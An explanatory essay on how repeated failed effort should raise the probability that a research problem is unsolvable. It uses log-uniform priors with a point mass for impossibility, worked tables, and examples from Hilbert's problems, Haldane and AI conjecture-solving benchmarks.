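# How failed effort changes the probability that a problem is unsolvable, and what further work is worth

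## The prior: unknown difficulty plus a chance of no solution

Some problems are of unknown difficulty. Nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work a solution would take, and in some cases nobody can say whether one exists. People still have to decide whether to work on them. Suppose a team of a hundred researchers has spent ten years on such a problem and failed. The problem may be harder than they had hoped, or it may have no solution, and whether they should carry on may depend on which is true. We can use probability theory to work out how strongly the failure supports each possibility, but we must first state what it was reasonable to believe before the work began.

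A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Bayesian Epistemology"). *Odds* express the same information as a ratio, so a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour. A *prior* is the credence, or set of credences, that a person holds before receiving a piece of evidence. Under *Bayes' rule*, the new odds between two possibilities are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first possibility to its probability under the second.

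Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, apply the rule to a missing letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens four drawers and finds nothing. This result is certain if the letter is elsewhere and has a probability of one half if it is in the desk. The odds that the letter is in the desk therefore fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probability falls from 80% to 67%.

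A research problem is like this desk in that the solution may lie somewhere within the range of effort people can make, or nowhere. But the person searching the desk knows how many drawers it has, while a research team has no equivalent count and needs another way to spread its credence over the amounts of effort a solution might take.

### Difficulty as a threshold

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, assumes that each problem has a fixed but unknown *difficulty* D. The complete solution arrives when total effort reaches D, and no part of it arrives earlier. Effort can be measured in any unit, but the person-year, one person working for one year, is convenient.

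The model suits one-off problems, where finding the first answer takes great labour and repeating it takes almost none. Cotton-Barratt's examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence. He contrasted these with giving a laptop to every child, which is hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well. The work of proofreading a 100,000-word book is even easier to estimate, because the slow and quick pages average out, which doesn't happen with a single question that nobody has answered before.

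The threshold leaves out luck, since two equally good teams might need different amounts of work to find the same answer. It also counts every person-year equally, although researchers differ, and does not account for partial solutions that have value. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged these limitations, but expected that allowing for luck and unequal resources would not change the results much.

### From ignorance to a log-uniform prior

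Suppose that D could be anything from 100 person-years to 100 million. If we don't know its order of magnitude, it is more natural to give equal probability to each factor of ten than to each person-year, so that D is as likely to be in 100–1,000 as in 1,000–10,000. This is called a *log-uniform prior* because it is even on a logarithmic scale. Every doubling of effort within the range then has the same chance of containing D. Treating every number in the range as equally likely would put 90% of the probability on difficulties above 10 million person-years and only 1% on those below one million, which is too strong an opinion for someone who claims not to know the order of magnitude.

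The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a more formal argument in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He held that if a change of scale makes a problem look different to someone, that person was not completely ignorant of the scale. He imagined two observers whose watches run at different rates. If neither knows the time scale of a process, they should use the same prior, even though their measurements differ by a constant factor.

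The same reasoning works for effort. Let f(D) be the probability density of the difficulty in person-years, and let a second person count in units that make every number c times larger. The rules of probability fix how a density changes with its units. If both people are to use the same function f, it must satisfy

f(D) = c · f(cD) for every positive c.

Setting D = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density must be proportional to 1/D. The area under 1/D between any number and its double is always ln 2, so every doubling again has an equal chance. Jaynes credited the rule to Harold Jeffreys, who reached it by a different argument.

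There is a difficulty at the ends. The total area under 1/D, from zero to infinity, is infinite, and probabilities must add up to 1. The prior therefore needs a lower bound a, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and an upper bound b, beyond which D would not lie if the problem has a solution. Between the bounds the density becomes 1/(D · ln(b/a)). Adding it up from a to some level of effort z gives the chance of success by that point:

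P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

This is the number of doublings from a to z divided by the number from a to b. If a = 100 and b = 100 million, the range spans six factors of ten. Effort of 1,000 person-years covers one of them, so the chance of success by then is one in six.

Scholars disagree about whether such a prior expresses ignorance. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any prior can, because probabilities over a full set of alternatives must add up to one, so we can't withhold belief from all of them at once. Jaynes thought that a theory of inference needs the notion of complete ignorance as much as arithmetic needs zero.

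Cotton-Barratt's case for the log-uniform prior does not depend on who is right. He assumed that people's real beliefs about a hard problem are too complicated to write down but probably form a smooth, broad hump on a logarithmic scale. The log-uniform prior, which is flat on that scale between two limits, is a crude approximation to that hump. In the case he drew, it was rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. As a rough test, he considered the approximation appropriate when there is no number X for which one would put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. Someone who fails the test knows something about D's order of magnitude and should use it. A prior with a different shape can change the answer.

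### Where the model came from

Priors of this kind were used earlier to predict how long things last. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) traces one version to the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who proposed in 1994 that someone who knows nothing about a thing's lifespan should give equal probability to every order of magnitude.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It forecasts when researchers will have a clear idea of how much progress is still needed, rather than when AGI will arrive. The paper's introduction, quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, compares this to forecasting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway, as opposed to when it will take off.

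They used a Pareto distribution for this waiting time. If the wait has already lasted t₀, the chance that it lasts until a later time t is (t₀/t)^α, where α sets how quickly the chance falls. With α = 1, the wait has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

One of their justifications goes back to Laplace. Ord works through the case where an event has the same chance k of happening in each short stretch of time, but k is unknown and every value from zero to some maximum K is equally probable. For a known k, the chance of still waiting at time t is e^(−kt). Averaged over k, this chance is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes indistinguishable from 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with α = 1. So a process that depends on luck, with an unknown rate, also leads to a distribution spread over many orders of magnitude. This is some reassurance about the threshold model, which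 leaves out luck.

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt used the Pareto model with resources in place of time. He saw no way to set its shape parameter, α, from first principles. He thought people find it easier to say how wide a range D might lie in than to choose a shape parameter, which was one of his reasons for proposing the box.

In a later essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt moved from single problems to whole fields and argued for a "law of logarithmic returns". If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the benefits of solving them, then each doubling of total work should bring roughly the same benefit. For someone who picks a problem at random from such a field, the log-uniform prior describes the actual spread of difficulties as well as a state of ignorance. Whether real fields meet these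 conditions is an empirical question.

### Adding the chance of no solution

The Pareto distribution and the box both assume that the problem can be solved. In the box, the chance of success reaches 100% when effort reaches b. Cotton-Barratt noted this assumption for the Pareto distribution and remarked that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

A reader on the forum LessWrong made the same point by asking how long one should expect to practise before the levitation spell from Harry Potter, Wingardium Leviosa, starts to work. If the box model is taken literally, with a lower and an upper bound on the hours of practice needed, each doubling between those bounds brings the same chance of success, and success is certain by the upper bound. Cotton-Barratt replied that he should have mentioned the assumption that the task is possible. He suggested that, for tasks that might be impossible,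 the model gives the chance of success conditional on the task being possible. The reader answered that the mathematics became too hard once failure had to change beliefs about both the effort required and whether the task could be done at all. Cotton-Barratt said the calculation is fairly simple with the box model and offered to do an example, though he thought a current estimate of the chance of impossibility would usually be enough for practical decisions.

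It is indeed fairly simple, once impossibility has a place in the prior. The *mixture prior* has two parts:

- a probability q₀ that no amount of effort solves the problem. This is a *point mass*, a lump of probability on a single possibility.
- the remaining 1 − q₀, which covers the possible difficulties between a and b. Here it follows the log-uniform prior.

One can think of the point mass as sitting at D = infinity. Ord does the same for lifespans in a footnote, allowing a nonzero chance that a thing lasts forever. For the spell, most people would put q₀ very close to 1. But q₀ should not be exactly 0 or 1 for any problem on which evidence is supposed to count because, as Norton points out, a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever happens.

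Cotton-Barratt (2014) came close to this prior in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He multiplied the box by p, the likelihood of eventual success, and observed that p would be very small for a perpetual motion machine. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave AGI an initial 10% to 20% chance of being impossible. In a separate calculation, Davidson spread 80% of his probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude of computing power, 4% to each, and kept 20% for larger amounts.

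That last 20% differs from q₀ because it covers problems that more effort would solve. There is a similar ambiguity in p, which Cotton-Barratt defined as the chance of success before resources reach the top of the box. In the mixture prior, q₀ is only the probability that the problem is unsolvable, so the upper bound b must be high enough to include every difficulty a solvable problem might have.

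### Survival probability and a running example

One more quantity is necessary before failure can count as evidence. The *survival probability* S(x) is the chance that a solvable problem still has no solution after effort x. The name comes from survival analysis, where it means the chance that a patient or a machine is still going at a given age. Under the log-uniform prior, for x between a and b,

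S(x) = 1 − ln(x/a)/ln(b/a) = ln(b/x)/ln(b/a).

S(x) equals 1 for x below a, and 0 from b onwards. It applies only to solvable problems. An unsolvable problem always stays open, so the overall chance that a problem is still open after effort x is q₀ + (1 − q₀) · S(x).

As a running example, let q₀ be 20%, a be 100 person-years and b be 100 million person-years. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real problem. The range contains about 20 doublings, and before any work starts, each has a 4% chance of containing D. The prior also comfortably passes Cotton-Barratt's test, because even assuming the problem is solvable, no factor of ten has more than a 17% chance of containing D.

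| Total effort x (person-years) | S(x) | Chance of a solution by x | Chance that the problem is still open at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 83.3% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 million | 33.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 10 million | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 million | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The last two columns give the probabilities before any work is done. On this prior, the team of a hundred researchers had a 13.3% chance of success in its ten years (1,000 person-years) and an 86.7% chance of having no solution by now, as is the case. Of that 86.7%, 20 percentage points come from the possibility that no solution exists, and the other 66.7 from the possibility that one exists but needs more than 1,000 person-years.

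## Saying what "unsolvable" means and choosing its starting probability

The mixture prior gives a probability q₀ to the claim that no amount of effort will solve the problem. Before choosing q₀, we have to write down what would count as a solution, so that the claim is precise enough to be true or false.

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone believes but nobody has proved. If the task is to find out whether the conjecture is true, either a proof or a counterexample solves the problem. If the task is to prove the conjecture, the problem is unsolvable when the conjecture is false. The right value of q₀ may therefore be very different for the two tasks, even though the conjecture is the same.

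Two sets of open problems for testing AI systems differ in what counts as a solution. FrontierMath: Open Problems asks for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, which a computer program then checks. If no such object exists, the task has no solution, and the makers of the set estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences and accepted a formal proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture was still a solvable task. The one exception Adamczewski noted is a conjecture independent of the proof system's axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics.

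### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

When people call a problem unsolvable, they may mean that:

- no amount of effort would produce a solution, so the problem is impossible in principle
- a solution may exist, but finding it would take more effort than the available budget or deadline allows
- the problem is ill-posed, so nothing would count as a solution
- researchers have given up the question and replaced it with a better one.

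q₀ is the probability that the problem is impossible in principle. A clear case is the tenth of the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert published after a lecture in 1900. He asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. As *Hilbert's problems* recounts, Yuri Matiyasevich settled the matter negatively in 1970, completing work by Julia Robinson, Hilary Putnam and Martin Davis. No such procedure exists.

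Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, counted a proof of impossibility as a solution, "although in another sense than that originally intended". His examples included squaring the circle and solving equations of the fifth degree by radicals. This is reasonable for anyone who wanted to know whether a procedure exists, but the problem is still unsolvable for someone who needed the procedure itself.

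A problem that is impossible in principle is easy to confuse with one that nobody knows how to start. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* distinguishes the two using teleportation. The true laws of physics might rule teleportation out, or they might allow it while present-day physics gives researchers no way to begin. The probability that the laws rule it out belongs in q₀. The lack of a starting point is a reason to expect a large D, and belongs in the range between a and b.

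An ill-posed problem has no D. Hilbert ended his list with what he called "a general problem", which was to develop the calculus of variations further. This branch of mathematics looks for the curve or surface that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. People can do good work on Hilbert's problem forever, but no theorem would finish it. According to the International Mathematical Union, mathematicians solved some of the problems on his list fairly quickly, left others open, and decided that some were not problems at all. The mixture prior doesn't apply to an ill-posed problem until someone supplies a test for success.

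### A limited budget works like extra point mass

Suppose that nobody will ever spend more than B person-years on a problem. The probability that the problem is unsolvable within the budget is then the chance that it is still open after effort B:

q₀ + (1 − q₀) · ln(b/B) / ln(b/a).

In the running example, the probability of failure with a budget of 100,000 person-years is 20% + 80% × ½ = 60%. Multiplying the years left by the number of people working turns a deadline into a budget. A new team of a hundred people with fifty years has a budget of 5,000 person-years, so its probability of failure is about 77%.

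The budget does not change the probabilities below B. Each doubling between 100 and 100,000 person-years still has a 4% chance of containing D. A new mixture prior with an upper bound of 100,000 and a point mass of 60% would give the same answers, so the limit works like extra point mass, except that a bigger budget removes some of it. Raising B to 1 million person-years lowers the 60% to 46.7%, but no budget lowers it below 20%.

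*OEIS Open* shows how much can depend on the budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the best language model that Adamczewski ran on the full set of 492 resolved 30%. With a limit of $200, a newer model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100, although it led the previous generation on that subset by only a few percentage points. The share resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. So at least some of the conjectures left unresolved at $50 could be resolved with a larger budget. We would also expect a roughly constant gain per tenfold increase if difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, at least in this range.

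### Restating the problem moves the probability

Hilbert observed that each age either solves its problems or drops them for new ones. One of his examples was the perpetual motion machine. After many failed attempts to build one, scientists asked instead what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible. This led to the law of conservation of energy, which explained why the machine could not be built.

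The failures were good evidence that the machine could not be built, but much weaker evidence that people could not achieve what they might have wanted it for. A miller who hoped for a wheel that turned by itself could still grind corn with water, wind or coal.

Suppose that the 20% in the running example consists of 12 percentage points where the problem as stated has no solution but another formulation would achieve the aim, and 8 points where nothing would achieve the aim. If we restate the problem in terms of the aim, the 12 points move from the point mass to the possible difficulties, and q₀ falls to 8%. Adding requirements raises q₀, because some solutions no longer count.

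Suppose work on the original formulation fails. Failure was certain in both parts of the 20%, so it can't change the ratio between them, which remains 3 to 2. Even if the failures convinced everyone that the original formulation has no solution, the probability that the aim is out of reach would only be 40%. To raise it further, we would need evidence about the other formulations.

A slip in the wording can have a similar effect. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave GPT models 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and asked for proofs or counterexamples. Some counterexamples, such as a group with one element or a graph with a single point, were so simple that the conjectures' authors had probably not meant to include them. In several cases the models also listed amendments that would rule out the counterexample. Such a counterexample disproves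 the conjecture as written but leaves the intended question open.

### Why q₀ should not be zero

Once the problem is clear, we need a number for q₀. Leaving it out would put all the probability on D, which is tempting because a prior spread evenly over every level of effort looks neutral. Philosophers and scientists in the early twentieth century were tempted to do the same in a different setting, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces how they dealt with it.

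In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered a population of n things in which the number with some property is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. If the first m things examined all have the property, the probability that all n have it is (m + 1)/(n + 1). If someone checks a thousand of a million apple trees and all thousand bear apples, the probability that all million do is only about 0.1%. It reaches one half only after someone has checked half the trees and found apples on all of them. Jeffreys later called this result preposterous.

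The cause is the prior, which spreads probability evenly over a million and one possibilities and so leaves less than one in a million for the general law that all the trees bear apples. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes this as, in effect, denying without evidence that a general law is ever true. In papers published between 1919 and 1923, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the law a positive probability of its own, whatever the size of the population. They also wrote Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The number by which evidence multiplies the odds later became known as the *Bayes factor*.

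In a paper published in 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a mixture of a point mass and a smooth distribution. Let k be the prior probability that exceptions to a law never occur, and spread the other 1 − k evenly over the possible rates of exceptions. After n cases without an exception, the probability of the law is

k(n + 1) / (kn + 1).

If k is 10%, a thousand cases raise the probability to about 99%. For any k above zero, the probability approaches 1 as n grows.

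"This problem stays open at every level of effort" is a general law too. If q₀ is zero, no amount of failure can raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable. In the running example, someone with q₀ = 0 would become increasingly confident that a solution lies just below 100 million person-years. If effort passed that level without success, Bayes' rule would give no answer, because it would require dividing by zero.

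Wrinch and Jeffreys's argument shows that q₀ should be positive, but not how large it should be. In the tests he published in 1935, Jeffreys gave the sharp hypothesis a probability of one half, as a formal way of saying that we don't know whether it is true. He also allowed for unequal prior probabilities where earlier knowledge favoured one side. For most research problems we have some such knowledge, so one half is only a fallback.

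### Can a mathematical fact have a probability of 20%?

Some people would object to any q₀ strictly between 0 and 1 when the impossibility would be mathematical. Whether a procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted exists does not depend on chance or on any physical fact. The axioms imply either that there is one or that there isn't.

Standard probability theory supports the objection. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require us to be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. No human can meet this standard, and the statistician I. J. Good recognised the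 problem in 1950.

Jeffreys accepted the objection about mathematical truth. He thought that the probability of Fermat's last theorem, given the data of pure mathematics, was either 0 or 1, and that we didn't know which. But he thought experience was relevant to whether the theorem could be proved, because that depends on what the human mind can do. In view of the failed attempts, he put the probability of a proof as small but not zero, and Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994.

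Another reply is to relax the laws. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person's probabilities need to respect a logical implication only once the person knows about it. On this view, someone who has not worked out the digit of π can rationally give the claim a probability of 10%. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this does not tell us which probability to choose before we have a proof.

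Their own answer treats a reasoner's probability for a mathematical statement as the price at which the reasoner would buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this condition. If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7. Its probabilities also don't settle at 0 or 1 for statements that nobody can prove or refute.

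Nobody could use this algorithm to calculate q₀ for a real problem, because it is extremely inefficient and its guarantees mostly concern the very long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. Bayes' rule also holds only approximately for someone who does not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. But the work is a good answer to the claim that intermediate probabilities for mathematical statements make no sense. It also gives them a practical meaning, since about one in five of the problems to which a well-calibrated person gives a q₀ of 20% will turn out to be unsolvable.

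For many problems, the objection hardly arises. For example, whether a cheap fusion reactor is possible depends partly on facts about materials and plasmas that we can learn only by observation. Ordinary probability theory covers this kind of uncertainty.

### Choosing a number from a reference class

Without better information, a sensible probability for a claim is the rate at which similar claims are true. Those similar claims are its *reference class*. If 30 of 100 comparable problems turned out to have no solution, 30% is a natural starting point for q₀.

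Haldane's 1932 paper contains an almost ideal case of choosing a starting probability without using the data to be tested. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about the same size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times out of 12. If they do, the plant's offspring recombine the two traits at a rate of exactly 50%, and if they don't, the rate is lower. Haldane therefore put a point mass of 11/12 on 50% and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly over the lower rates. He then took a family of 400 seedlings in which 160 showed recombination, and the probability that the rate was exactly 50% fell to 2.8%. Etz and Wagenmakers think this may be the first concrete use of a mixture of a point mass and a continuous distribution.

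Research problems rarely have such a clear reference class. In his Global Priorities Project essay, Cotton-Barratt described problems of unknown difficulty partly as ones that don't fit easily into a class of similarly difficult tasks. But a rough class may still be enough to distinguish a q₀ of 2% from one of 40%.

The reference class has to match the task. The models that Jenne and colleagues tested proposed counterexamples to 70 of the 200 conjectures and proofs of 55, and left 75 unresolved. Of these proposed answers, 84% passed a check by another instance of the same model. If the task is to prove a recently published conjecture as stated, these results suggest a q₀ of roughly 30% or more, since some of the unresolved conjectures may also be false. If the task is to settle the conjecture either way, it is unsolvable only in cases such as independence from the axioms, so q₀ should be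 far smaller.

Even within this sample, the easy cases are a poor guide to the difficult ones. The first round of attempts produced 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs. In the third round, a stronger model tried the conjectures still unsettled after two rounds and found 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs. These later results suggest that an estimate from the first round alone would have overstated the share of false conjectures among the remaining problems.

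Lists of famous problems are worse, because whether a problem gets onto the list depends partly on whether it has a solution. Imagine a large number of problems that all follow the running example, so that 20% are unsolvable. After 100,000 person-years of work on each, 60% of the problems are still open, and a third of those are unsolvable. After 10 million person-years, 60% of the problems still open are unsolvable. A list of long-standing open problems therefore gives too high a q₀ for a new problem, even if the list was compiled without mistakes.

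Lists of successes have the opposite fault. Adamczewski points out that announcements of open problems solved by AI don't list every problem the systems attempted, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. Lists of settled problems also leave out unsolvable problems that nobody has proved unsolvable.

The compiler's taste also matters. Hilbert thought that a good problem should be difficult but "not completely inaccessible", and presumably chose his problems accordingly. For *OEIS Open*, an earlier team asked a language model to pick conjectures that were good candidates for automated proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the final set.

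A better approach is to choose problems at random and follow each one from when it was first stated. Jenne and colleagues came fairly close by picking 200 recent papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures did not dominate. However, the people who published the conjectures had probably tried to prove them first. When several reference classes seem equally suitable but give different answers, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several values of q₀, such as 5%, 20% and 50%.

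### Counting the same failure twice

People usually start to wonder whether a problem is unsolvable after attempts to solve it have failed, so they can easily count those failures twice, once when choosing q₀ and again when updating it.

Suppose that 100,000 person-years of work have failed in the running example. Failure was certain if the problem is unsolvable and had a probability of one half if it is solvable. The odds of unsolvability therefore double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. A newcomer reads about the problem's history, reasonably concludes that there is a one in three chance that it has no solution, and enters 33% as q₀. The calculation then doubles the odds again and gives 50%, because the newcomer has counted the same 100,000 person-years twice.

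Using long-standing open problems as the reference class leads to the same error less visibly, because failed attempts are part of why those problems are on the list. Haldane may have come close to this error too. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He justified a positive prior probability that it has no exceptions, and mentioned in the same passage that very large samples contained none. Etz and Wagenmakers remark that his interest in this special value sounds data-driven. If the size of k already reflects the sample, the sample should not also go into the formula.

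There are two ways to avoid this. One is to start with the probability that would have been reasonable before the work began, as Cotton-Barratt recommended for the prior over difficulty, and update on all the failure since then. The other is to estimate the probability of unsolvability from everything known today and update only on future work. The range of difficulties must then also start from today. After 100,000 person-years of failure, the remaining 67% belongs between 100,000 and 100 million person-years, because the work has already ruled out lower difficulties.

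Hindsight can make it hard to recover what people believed before the work began, but what they wrote when they first posed the problem may help. Another way is to work backwards from a current estimate. If someone now thinks there is a 33% chance that the problem is unsolvable, halving the odds gives the 20% they should have believed at the start. If 20% seems far too high or too low for a problem nobody had yet tried to solve, they should reconsider either today's estimate or the range of difficulties they have assumed.

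## Updating on failure, step by step

Suppose that people have spent x person-years on a problem and have not solved it. This failure was certain if the problem is unsolvable and had a probability of S(x) if it is solvable, so Bayes' rule gives

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × 1/S(x).

The multiplier 1/S(x) is the Bayes factor for failure. It is never less than 1, because S(x) is never more than 1, so failure can't make it more likely that a solution exists. Solving for q(x) gives

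q(x) = q₀ / (q₀ + (1 − q₀) · S(x)).

q(x) is q₀ divided by the overall probability that the problem would still be open after effort x.

With the log-uniform prior, the Bayes factor for x between a and b is

1/S(x) = ln(b/a) / ln(b/x),

which is the number of doublings in the whole range divided by the number still ahead. In the running example, 10,000 person-years use up two of the six factors of ten, so the Bayes factor is 6/4, or 1.5. The odds that the problem is unsolvable rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the probability from 20% to 27%.

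We can find the chance per doubling, the probability that doubling the total effort brings the solution, in the same way. Before any work, each doubling has a probability of (1 − q₀) · ln 2 / ln(b/a) of containing D, which is 4.0% in the running example. Failure up to x removes nothing from the doublings still ahead, so we only have to divide by the same denominator as before:

chance per doubling = (1 − q₀) · [ln 2 / ln(b/a)] / (q₀ + (1 − q₀) · S(x)).

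This holds as long as the whole of the next doubling lies within the range, so for x between a and b/2.

| Effort that has failed (person-years) | Bayes factor | Probability of unsolvability, q(x) | Chance per doubling | Chance per doubling if q₀ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 23% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 27% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 33% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
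| 1 million | 3 | 43% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| 10 million | 6 | 60% | 12.0% | 30.1% |

A hundred researchers who work on the problem for ten years without solving it should therefore raise their probability that it is unsolvable from 20% to 23%, which gives them little reason to stop.

### Why one chance falls while the other rises

In the table, after 10 million person-years of failure, the chance that anyone will ever solve the problem has fallen from 80% to 40%, yet the chance that the next doubling of effort will solve it has risen from 4% to 12%.

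The same thing happens with the missing letter, which has an 80% chance of being in one of the desk's eight drawers. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the general formulas. After n empty drawers,

- the probability that the letter is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n)
- the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − n).

After one, four and seven empty drawers, the probability that the letter is in the desk is 78%, 67% and 33%, while the probability that it is in the next drawer is 11%, 17% and 33%. The two are equal after seven empty drawers because only one drawer is left.

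Arbital's *Belief revision as probability elimination* explains where such numbers come from, using socks that may be in a dresser with eight drawers. Each drawer starts with a 10% probability of containing the socks, and "somewhere else" starts with 20%. Finding a drawer empty eliminates its 10%, and we rescale the rest to add up to 100%. After six empty drawers, 40 percentage points remain, 10 for each of the two closed drawers and 20 for somewhere else. Rescaling multiplies each by 2.5, so the next drawer has a 25% chance of containing the socks, and there is a 50% chance that they are not in the dresser.

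Rescaling raises the probability of every remaining possibility by the same factor, including "somewhere else". The dresser as a whole becomes less probable only because it has fewer unsearched drawers left. Both changes come from the same calculation, so we can't accept one and reject the other.

The running example is like a desk with 25 drawers, each with a 4% chance of containing the solution. Twenty of them are the doublings between a and b. The other five are locked, and together they represent the 20% chance that no solution exists. After 10 million person-years, people have opened between 16 and 17 drawers. Of the eight or so that remain, five are locked, so the probability that the problem is unsolvable is about 60%, and the next drawer has about a one in eight chance of containing the solution. Unlike the drawers of an ordinary desk, each takes as much work to open as all the earlier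 ones together, so the chance of success per person-year falls even though the chance per doubling rises.

In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt also updated the box by cutting off the difficulties that failure had ruled out and rescaling the rest. But he included no point mass for the problem being unsolvable, so the chance of success per doubling rises much faster (last column of the table) and reaches 100% at 50 million person-years. With the point mass, the final doubling has only about a one in six chance of success.

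Falk and colleagues found an example of reasoning without a point mass in a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. As people smash one bust after another without finding it, he becomes more confident about the next, until he is certain about the last. His arithmetic is correct if his theory must be true. If he had given the theory an even chance at the start, the last bust would have had a one in seven chance of containing the pearl.

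These probabilities rise only for someone who has watched the failures happen. In another of the fictional cases, from Graham Greene, a host invites six guests to pull one Christmas cracker each. He tells them that one cracker contains a bomb and the others contain large cheques, though the bomb may be a hoax. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If there is an even chance that the bomb exists, the first guest faces a risk of 1/12, and a sixth guest who has watched five harmless crackers faces a risk of 1/7. But the chance that the first five crackers are all harmless is only 7/12, so before the game starts, the sixth guest's risk is 7/12 × 1/7 = 1/12, the same as everyone else's.

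Similarly, before any work begins, the problem has a one in three chance of still being open after 10 million person-years. Multiplying this by the 12% chance that the next doubling solves it gives 4%, the same as for every other doubling. Someone making a plan at the outset should use 4%, and someone deciding whether to continue after 10 million person-years should use 12%.

The rising chance also depends on failures ruling something out. Suppose that an absent-minded professor immediately forgets which drawers she has searched, and so picks one of the eight at random each time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use a model of this kind for an AI agent looking through old records for a detail that may not be there. Let p be the probability that the detail is in the records, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance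 that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

This chance never rises. With the desk's numbers (p = 0.8 and α = 1/8), it falls from 10% to 8.8% after four failures and to 7.6% after seven. After seven failures, an orderly searcher's chance would have risen to 33%.

The threshold model assumes an orderly search, since failure after effort x rules out every difficulty up to x. If researchers unknowingly keep repeating one another's unsuccessful attempts, their situation is closer to the professor's, and they learn less from their failures.

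### Why early failures move the probability so little

In the running example, a thousand person-years of failed work raises the probability that the problem is unsolvable by only three percentage points, because failure was likely either way. The probability of failure was 100% if the problem is unsolvable and 83% if it is solvable.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Read the Sequences) states that the average of the beliefs we might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each, must equal our current belief. Before work starts in the running example, there is a 13.3% chance that 1,000 person-years will bring a solution, in which case the probability of unsolvability falls to zero. There is an 86.7% chance that they won't, in which case it rises to 23.1%. The weighted average is still 20%, because the small rise is much more likely than the large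 fall. Over 10 million person-years, success is twice as likely as failure, so failure would be more surprising and would raise the probability to 60%.

The effect of a failure therefore depends on how much success we expected. Davidson gave an example in a 2021 forum discussion of the Open Philanthropy report on AGI. Suppose someone puts 20% on AGI being impossible and treats each year of research since 1956 as a failed attempt. They might model the other 80% with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. The probability that AGI is impossible then rises to 92% by 2020. If the first attempt instead has a 1 in 100 chance, the probability rises to only 29%. Solving the formula for q(x) for the survival probability gives about 2% in the first case and 61% in the second.

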